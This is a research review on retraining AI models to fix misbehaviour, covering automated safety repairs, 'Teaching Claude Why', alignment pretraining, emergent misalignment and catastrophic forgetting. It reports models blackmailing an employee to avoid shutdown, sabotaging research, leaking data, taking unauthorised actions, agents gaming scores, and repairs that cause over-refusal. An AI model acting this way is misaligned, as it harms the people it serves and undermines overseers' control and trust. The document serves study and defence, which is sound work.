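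The benchmark gains carried over to the three-turn audit much better for prompt injection than for deception. The audit score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1, which is in line with the 79% of the gap closed on the benchmarks. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the repair had closed 82% of the benchmark gap. A mid-ranked method for repairing deception did just as well in the audit, with a score of 5.4. The benchmark and audit scales aren't directly comparable, but a model with an audit score of 5.7 still has a serious problem with deception.

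Optimising several benchmarks at once appears to be essential. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on another benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. The repair carried over to the tool-using benchmark, with a gain of 69.4% according to a chart in the full report. A developer who checked for transfer only on that benchmark would have thought the repair was general.

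The result for jailbreaks was clearer. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and each team's average change on the benchmarks it hadn't optimised for was close to zero. Single benchmarks also rewarded refusal. On StrongREJECT, one of the three, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed.

### The cost in instruction-following

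Instruction-following fell in all ten repaired models in the study by Chen and colleagues, according to its appendix. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points in the repairs for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination, which means that the model broke an instruction on 19 to 24 more of the 200 test prompts. The reward-hacking repair also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Every method the study reports had nevertheless passed a capability gate, which compares the repaired model with the original on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. Anthropic accordingly announced that the agents had found fixes "without degrading capabilities".

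These models passed the gate because, with so few prompts, it rejects only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but if the repairs had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000, the same as tossing ten tails in a row. Several repairs started from the same model, so the ten results aren't fully independent, but the claim that nothing was lost is still hard to support.

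A plausible cause is that many of these repairs teach a model to resist something in its prompt, such as a hidden command, a bribe or a false premise. A model that learns this too broadly will also resist legitimate instructions. The agent that wrote the deception method added the formatting examples to prevent this, but the deception repair is still among the five with the largest drops.

### Ten behaviours at once

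Repairing one behaviour could also make another worse, as happened with shortcuts in image classifiers. To test for this, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The Petri audit covered ten behaviours together, from a somewhat different list. Trade-offs between behaviours were mild. All ten behaviours improved in 116 of 340 repaired versions of GLM-4-32B and 141 of 227 repaired versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

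The serious trade-off was between safety and helpfulness. In these runs, the agents' submissions also had to pass a check for over-refusal. The best GLM-4-32B version that passed closed 21.6% of the safety gap, on a score that also penalised behaviours left unimproved. Another version closed 48.0% but refused too many harmless requests to pass.

| Behaviour in GLM-4-32B | Gap closed by best accepted version | Gap closed by rejected version |
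|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for this model and 84 of the 90 for the larger one. Without the check, the agents would have handed over a model that looked more than twice as safe, partly because it was less willing to help. A better method might avoid this trade-off, but the agents didn't find one in a week of searching.

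### A trial on a frontier model

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, and could only create training data. In about 60 hours they tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and closed 65% of the safety gap in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after its full training, scored 72%.

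That is a striking result for so little data, especially since data alone had barely reduced sycophancy in the small Qwen model. A more capable model may learn more from the same kind of example, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. The comparison with the released model also favours the agents, because they chose their best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic presumably didn't train the released model to do well on this audit.

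Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison is not very informative, because production training has to cover many more than ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues also warn that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

### How far the results reach

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but it compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

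The researchers also had to submit a plan without seeing any results and couldn't revise it, while the agents typically scored about 150 methods per behaviour. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, a plan that makes one benchmark slightly worse gets zero, even if a single revision might have fixed it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They did find that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own.

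Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The held-out benchmarks and audits are less prone to this inflation. A monitor found attempts to game the score in 2.4% of the agents' runs, and none of those runs produced a reported method.

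The largest limitation is that agents can only optimise what someone has already learned to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that on tasks without a reliable check, automated research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Optimisation would make this worse by favouring the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer because they can use a benchmark to judge whether a repair works. This helps with familiar behaviours such as sycophancy, but not with failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. Even for familiar behaviours, benchmarks can mislead, as the deception audits show.

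The study also doesn't test whether the repairs last. Developers often follow safety training with a long period of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, which rewards a model for getting results. This later training might undo a repair that took 30 minutes of training.

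## Whether a fix reaches cases unlike its training data

A repaired model may behave well in the situations it was trained on but change little in others, as happened when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in staged dilemmas. They compared training data that closely resembled the failed test with data that looked nothing like it.

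### What the safety training had missed

In the best-known of these dilemmas, the model handles a company's email and has a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two related tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

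Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the cause is the lack of tool use in safety training, and the effect of the AI's name in the scenario is one piece of evidence for this. On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when it was called Claude than when it had a random name. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, so under another name it may have relied more on what it had learned from text about AIs in general. But it still misbehaved at quite a high rate when called Claude, so the name can't fully explain the behavior.

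The researchers also changed existing safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request and the model learns to decline. They kept the requests but added descriptions of software tools that were useless for the task, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The model improved faster on the staged dilemmas during reinforcement learning on a mix that included these exercises. The researchers call the effect substantial in the study's summary, but small but significant in the detailed results. Some of it may come from the new system prompts, a few of which made the exercise harder by describing circumstances that would make the harmful request acceptable.

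The researchers consider accidental rewards for bad behaviour an unlikely cause of misalignment because it kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the new data. However, that experiment used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it is good evidence that those exercises were not the cause but weaker evidence that training on tasks such as programming was not.

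### Copying the test or explaining the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the harmful option. This reduced the rate of harmful choices on the test only from 22% to 15%.

Next, they changed how the assistant explained itself. They generated answers using a system prompt with added instructions, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then removed those instructions before training the model on the answers. In one answer, the assistant responds to an unfair comparison with another system by calling it flawed, explaining why falsifying the data would be wrong and deciding to raise the matter through proper channels. Training on such answers cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as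 much data cut it to about 1%.

The third remedy used conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. For example, a power grid's security architect wants automated defences to act more often without human approval, because attackers exploit the delay. The assistant discusses the risks of both options, declines to pick a threshold on its own, and suggests ways to speed up human approval. Nobody threatens to shut the assistant down, and it has no tools to misuse. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test.

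| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, correct decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' questions | – | 2% |
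| Advice, without rewriting the assistant's answers | – | 19% |

The last row shows that training on the advice was barely better than no extra training when one step in generating the advice was left out. In that step, a fresh copy of Claude read each finished conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants the model to have. It then rewrote the answer to fit that text more closely.

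Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The dilemmas support this, because the assistant avoids the harmful option in both sets of transcripts and only the reasoned answers helped much. But the added instructions also called for openness and deference to humans, so the assistant may have acted differently in other ways too. The 19% result is harder to explain by reasons alone. Claude had been told to follow the constitution when it wrote those answers, so they probably already contained some ethical reasoning. Rewriting them changed their content, style and quality together, and the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

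*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar limit to selecting examples by their actions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use transcripts made the model leak confidential information more often in the same kind of test, and removing the transcripts that contained harmful actions hardly lowered the leak rate. The damage was narrow, as blackmail stayed below 3% and tests detected no scheming. Still, the result suggests that checking only the assistant's actions can miss what a model will learn from a transcript.

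### A repair that blinds the test

Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test can remove the visible failure but leave the wider fault in place, and the test can then no longer detect that fault. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risk a worse problem than the small gain from such training. The training did not improve results on their broader automated assessment, in which one model probes another for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on that assessment.

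A small calculation shows what is lost. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a repair has removed the wider fault. A model without the fault passes the test 95% of the time, and a model that still has it passes 10% of the time. If the repaired model passes, the chance that the fault is gone rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 90\%$$

Now suppose the developer trained on close copies of the test, so that a model with the fault also passes 95% of the time. After the same pass, the chance that the model has the fault is still 50%, so the developer has a better score but no new information about whether the fix worked.

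Kutasov and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a real example. Anthropic trained it on the dilemmas resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the dilemmas. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training data caused the gap. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because they trained the same model on either the dilemmas or the advice.

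The advice result also needs some caution, because the researchers checked scores on the staged dilemmas while trying many datasets, so the rate of about 1% partly reflects picking the best of them. The broader assessment is less exposed to this selection, though it also covers a limited list of failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in new kinds of scenario and found that later Claude models still sometimes took unauthorised actions, although they told the people involved.

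The published blackmail scenario may no longer be very useful for testing newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method, reran it a few times on recent models from three developers, and they declined to blackmail anyone even without the method. These models may be better behaved in general, or they may have learned about the scenario from training text that discusses it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the second possibility by using models whose initial training ended before the scenario became public.

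They make an exception for narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak, where they consider it sensible to train directly on the failing cases. The test then covers most of what needs fixing, so few failures go undetected when the score improves. But it is hard to know beforehand that a fault is narrow. Inoculation by fine-tuning doesn't settle this, because it measures whether the model can learn more cases of the same kind, not whether the cause also produces failures of other kinds.

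### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

If the model falls back on what it has read about AIs, developers can also change what it reads. Kutasov and colleagues took a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained as an assistant, and continued its training on synthetic documents. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing Claude's constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then briefly trained the model on ordinary chats so that it could hold conversations.

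Training on a large set of documents that emphasized positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other staged dilemmas. In a related experiment, more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling as the dataset grew to 350 million tokens. These figures aren't comparable with the 1% from the advice data, because these models had received much less safety training and were tested only on blackmail.

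One group of about 12,000 stories showed characters with good "mental health" who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The narration described what they were thinking. Adding these stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was necessary, or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

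Models also learned the constitution better from documents than from chat. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same information into questions and answers, the models remembered less of it and made up more. The researchers suggest that a model picks up facts mainly from documents, while answers in a chat might teach it that the assistant tends to invent things.

Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models hadn't merely memorised it. That's plausible, but models trained on more documents would probably do better on both measures anyway. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which suggests that the training only partly worked. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

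### Does the improvement survive reinforcement learning?

Later training could undo all of this. To find out, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and gave each the same reinforcement learning:

- one with ordinary fine-tuning only
- one with constitutional documents first, then the same ordinary fine-tuning
- one with the documents, then high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
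- one with the documents, then high-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs

The versions trained on documents and good examples kept their lead over the baseline and continued to improve, so the effects of the different stages added up.

This result is encouraging but covers only the easier case, because the reinforcement learning again consisted of harmlessness exercises. Training that rewards a model for finishing programming tasks might counteract the fix. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encourages that.

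### From chat examples to an agent with tools

The success of the advice data shows that chat examples can change how a model acts with tools. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this doesn't always happen, using two open Qwen models. Li and Wichers are in Anthropic's fellows programme and their three co-authors, including Kutasov, are at Anthropic, so this isn't an independent replication, but anyone can run the same models.

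A toy experiment by Li and Wichers's team shows how examples alone can be ambiguous. A model trained on statements such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie might learn to favor affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. The team trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations, so any difference between the two came from the explanations. The first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

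They then applied the method to agents. In the test, the model again managed email for a company that might replace it, and it had opportunities to leak data or endanger an employee. The fine-tuning data consisted of single questions and answers, with no tools. The documents described a set of principles and the reasons behind them.

| Model | Before | Chat examples with reasoning | Documents, then chat examples |
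|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, training on chat examples left more than two thirds of the misconduct. Training on documents first and then chat examples nearly eliminated it, while documents alone were far less effective. On the newer Qwen3-32B, the advantage of adding documents shrank as the amount of data grew. With up to 80,000 chat examples that included reasoning, misconduct approached zero without any documents. Chat training can therefore reduce misconduct in agentic tasks, but it may need far more examples.

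The repair was also closer to the test than the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* was. Its principles dealt specifically with self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the same temptation the test presents, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The result shows that the repair carried over from conversation to action, but not that it reached other kinds of misconduct.

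Li and colleagues also compared reasons with rules more directly than *Teaching Claude Why* did. They started with five rules and either explained the values behind each or split it into many detailed subrules, keeping the amount of training data equal. Both versions led to less misconduct than the bare rules. The explanations did more than the subrules to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this kind of reasoning appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

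### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The closest test by another group is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), from Geodesic Research, British universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using synthetic documents about AIs for about 1% of the text. The AIs in these documents behaved well in high-stakes situations in one version and badly in another. To test the models, the researchers described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would help the AI preserve itself, gain power or deceive someone.

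For most of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 per question. The other questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
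| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The improvement was about as large on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. This is a good sign, although those questions covered the same sort of risks in the same format as the matched ones. After assistant training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, which makes the method practical for repairing an existing base model.

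The second row supports the idea that models pick up bad expectations from what people write about AI, but other results fit less well. Stories about badly behaved AIs had no effect on the textbook questions, and after assistant training, the model trained on those stories chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference to begin with. Tice and colleagues measured which answer a model picks, which may not predict what it would do with a company's email.

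In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested models' actions as well as their answers. They first trained small models on harmful requests, contrasting refusals with successful jailbreaks, but the defence generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They then followed the method from *Teaching Claude Why*, using Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution, none of which contained a harmful request.

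They added a control that the original study lacked. Opus 5 wrote a second set of about the same size by nearly the same procedure, but from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical principles. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a LoRA add-on on each set and subtracted one from the other:

$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K$$

$B_C A_C$ is the change that the constitution data made to the model's parameters, and $B_K A_K$ is the change that the control data made. Subtraction should cancel what they share, such as Claude's writing style, and leave the effect of the values.

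On Qwen3.5-4B, the fix almost eliminated leaks in staged agentic dilemmas. When attackers built up to a harmful request over several turns, the share of conversations in which the model resisted rose by about 30 points. The constitution data alone raised it by about 15 points. The control data weakened the model's defences, so well-written text from a stronger model isn't enough. The effects were smaller and less consistent in three other model families. The repaired model also refused 10 to 18 points more harmless requests, so some of its resistance to attacks may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

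### Repeated rounds of finding and fixing

Another way to reach unfamiliar cases is to keep looking for new failures and retrain the model on each batch. Researchers tried this on language models well before agents with tools were common, using a method called dynamic adversarial data collection. People write examples that fool the current model, the developer retrains it on them, and the people try to fool the new version. Early projects ran for one to three rounds. They fixed some types of error but didn't necessarily improve results outside adversarial tests.

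*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) extended this to 20 rounds of language inference questions about a small set of passages. On an expert-written test about the same passages, models trained this way made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples. This result doesn't show whether the gain extends to other material.

Deployed systems also go through rounds of finding and fixing faults, as Waymo's driverless cars did over their handling of school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to wait while a school bus shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that some of its cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. It traced this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users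 will do. The new software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus, and an older feature meant to let buses through then made the car move.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. The report does not state whether Waymo retrained a model or rewrote a rule, so this is an example of how far a fix reaches, but not necessarily of targeted retraining.

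The Austin school district reported further violations after the updates, five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars still running the old software, but the update was complete by December.

A preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt, and in March the board was still investigating the cause. The November update had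 changed what a car does once it is waiting for a school bus, so it doesn't help when a person tells the car that it doesn't need to wait.

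## What retraining damages elsewhere and how to detect it

All of a network's behaviour depends on the same parameters, so training on a few hundred examples of one failure also changes what the model does with other inputs. A short calculation shows when this does harm. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss on a repair example $A$, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters raises that loss fastest, and let $g_B$ be the same for an unrelated case $B$. A training step of size $\eta$ on $A$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_A$, which changes the loss on $B$ by about

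$$\Delta \ell_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the loss on $B$ also falls, which is how a repair can spread to new cases. If they point in opposing directions, the loss on $B$ rises, and repair data that contains nothing like $B$ won't correct this.

For a case the model already handles well, $g_B$ starts out close to zero, so the first few steps do little damage. The damage builds up as the parameters move further from their starting values. The image classifier results fit this pattern. Five gentle steps left the ImageNet accuracy of AdaVision's model unchanged, while twenty passes over 20 teddy bear pictures lowered the smaller classifier's accuracy on unrelated pictures by nearly four points.

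Researchers often measure a model's drift during retraining by the KL divergence between its old and new outputs, but drift is only a rough guide to damage. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between drift and the loss of other abilities. In one pair of its training runs on a small Qwen model, the run with three times the drift lost slightly less of its other abilities (11.9 points against 14.0).

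### Lost abilities

Catastrophic forgetting can be severe even when a model learns the new task well. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked answers to undergraduate chemistry questions. Accuracy on new chemistry questions rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, but the average over six general tests fell from 65.5 to 53.4.

The damage behind that average was uneven. Instruction-following fell from 74.3 to 35.3, which accounts for just over half of the net loss. Programming fell from 65.8 to 54.8, while a test of working out what a pronoun refers to rose from 71.1 to 73.7. The model had trained on only one type of answer, so it may have learned to answer everything that way. Instruction-following also fell in all ten automated safety repairs, so it seems a good ability to check first.

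In a more extreme case, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A judge preferred the model's chat answers to those of GPT-4 41.6% of the time before the training and 0.0% of the time afterwards.

Retraining can even damage the ability it is meant to improve. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers that came without reasoning. Its responses became 29% shorter, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. The training answers were apparently good enough, because another way of training on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%.

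### Refusing too much

Safety repairs are especially likely to cause over-refusal if the repair data lacks harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

Harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, so a small increase in the refusal rate affects many people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a repair cuts the share of these that get a harmful answer from 35% to 5% but raises the refusal rate for harmless requests by two percentage points. The repair prevents 30 harmful answers and causes about 2,000 needless refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are dangerous enough, but a developer needs to measure both rates to make the comparison.

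The measured rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests the developer tries. Zhang and colleagues report that a model trained against jailbreaks with one of A3's comparison methods was too defensive on 8.3% of the harmless validation requests but on only 0.9% of those from the set-aside hypotheses. A developer who tested on only one of these sets could have judged the same model acceptable or poor, depending on the set.

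Teaching a model to say "I don't know" carries a similar risk. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about images, counts every correct answer lost to abstention as a negative flip. It sets the threshold for abstaining by measuring those losses on held-out images.

### Broad changes from narrow data

Besides removing abilities, narrow training can add unintended behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training data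 asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model was apparently learning about the assistant's intentions rather than about code.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined why the damage is broad but uneven. They compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that the shift on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on unrelated test questions. This would be expected if both shifts depend on the same parameters. The original model's activity on a question also helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

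Emergent misalignment is probably rare in ordinary repairs, because most repair data shows good behaviour. The risk is greater for the model that generates the training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write flawed code, so that its output can train a flaw detector, is building much the same dataset as Betley and colleagues did.

### Errors that move from case to case

Research on negative flips began with image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* compared two copies of a large ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each was right on 78.3% of the test pictures, but they differed on 10.4%. If each copy was right on half of those, replacing the first with the second would introduce errors on 5.2% of all pictures, or about one in fifteen of those the first copy had right.

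Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. Fine-tuning BERT again with a different random seed turned 2.3% to 4.2% of all cases from right to wrong on four tasks, while average accuracy changed by less than a point. Moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points on one task but turned 2.8% of the cases from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported that these negative flips are more common when the new model is only slightly better than the old one. A narrow repair also raises overall accuracy only slightly, but it should introduce fewer new errors than switching to a new model because fine-tuning starts from the old one.

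Recent language models appear to lose correct answers at much higher rates when they are updated. Sheng and Lu tested five updates on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found that the new version got 25% to 29% of the questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. Four of the five updates still raised accuracy.

Much of this may reflect lucky guesses rather than lost ability. The old versions answered only 28% to 42% of the questions correctly, and the questions have up to ten options. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of ten options at random, 16% to 29% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The next version would get nine tenths of those wrong, which alone gives a negative flip rate of 14% to 26%. On school mathematics problems, which are hard to get right by guessing, the rate was as low as 2.6% for one update but reached 23.6% for another.

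Asking each question several times helps separate real changes from luck. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions from successive versions of Llama and Qwen. Most questions showed no reliable change. Of the questions left after excluding those a model nearly always got right or wrong, the Qwen update reliably improved 47% and worsened 39%, for an overall gain of 2.8 points. Comparing only one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes and reported a change for 25% of the questions that had none.

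### Replay and a penalty on drift

The gradients also show how replay prevents damage and why it slows the repair. Suppose $g_A$ and $g_B$ both have length 1 and $g_A \cdot g_B = -0.3$. Training on $A$ alone lowers the loss on $A$ by $\eta$ per step and raises the loss on $B$ by $0.3\eta$. If half of each training batch consists of cases like $B$, both losses fall by $0.35\eta$ per step, so $B$ is no longer damaged, but the repair of $A$ is only about a third as fast. A3's Llama repair is an extreme example, in which 85% of the training budget went to ordinary data and there was little improvement in sycophancy.

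Replay also needs suitable ordinary data, which people repairing someone else's model often lack. They can instead use the old model's own answers to general questions, as A3 did. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a related method that tries to restore lost abilities after the new training by matching the old model on general prompts. After chemistry training, this method raised the average on general tests from 53.4 to 60.2, recovering a bit more than half of the loss, while chemistry accuracy stayed at 66%.

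A developer can also add a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{repair}}(\theta) + \beta \sum_{x \in R} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $R$ is a set of inputs on which the model's outputs should stay the same, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Small changes add almost nothing to the penalty. If a classifier with two labels gave the correct label a probability of 90% and now gives it 85%, the divergence is 0.011. If the probability drops to 60%, the divergence is 0.226, about 20 times as large.

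The penalty requires the old model's output for every input in $R$, which takes extra computing or storage. A large $\beta$ can also block the repair, and if $R$ includes cases the old model got wrong, the penalty preserves those errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* therefore gives extra weight to the training examples that the old model got right. On ImageNet, this cut negative flips between two runs of a small classifier from 6.44% to 2.35% of all pictures, with almost no change in the error rate (30.3% against 30.5%). Giving those examples more weight in ordinary training, without matching the old model's outputs, left negative flips at 5.72%.

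Xie and colleagues applied their penalty only to cases that the old model got right and the model in training got wrong. Averaged over seven language tasks, negative flips fell from 4.3% to 3.0% for a retrained BERT of the same size and from 4.6% to 2.9% for a larger one, and accuracy rose by more than a point for both. But on one of the largest tasks, negative flips for the same-sized BERT rose from 3.6% to 4.3%. Letting five separately trained models vote reduced the same-sized BERT's average more, to 1.9%, but the developer then has to run all five.

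Another option is to keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the requests in three of their updates. Only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164. In the others, the correct answers lost by using the old model cancelled out the errors avoided.

### Small adapters

LoRA's small add-ons limit how far a model can move. For a matrix $W$ of the network, training adjusts only a low-rank addition

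$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. The developer can also remove the adapter and get the original model back exactly.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with adapters on programming and mathematics kept more of their other abilities than fully fine-tuned ones, but usually learned less of the new material. An adapter's small size does not guarantee safety, because even a small adapter acts on every input. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter can produce emergent misalignment.

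### Training on the model's own outputs

The most promising recent approach trains a model on answers it generates itself during training, called on-policy data, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses answers from people or another model. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on a larger Llama model's correct answers with reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own attempts. They trained models on instruction-following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, then measured accuracy on the trained task and on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in points.

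| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: trained task | Fine-tuning: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: trained task | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
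| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

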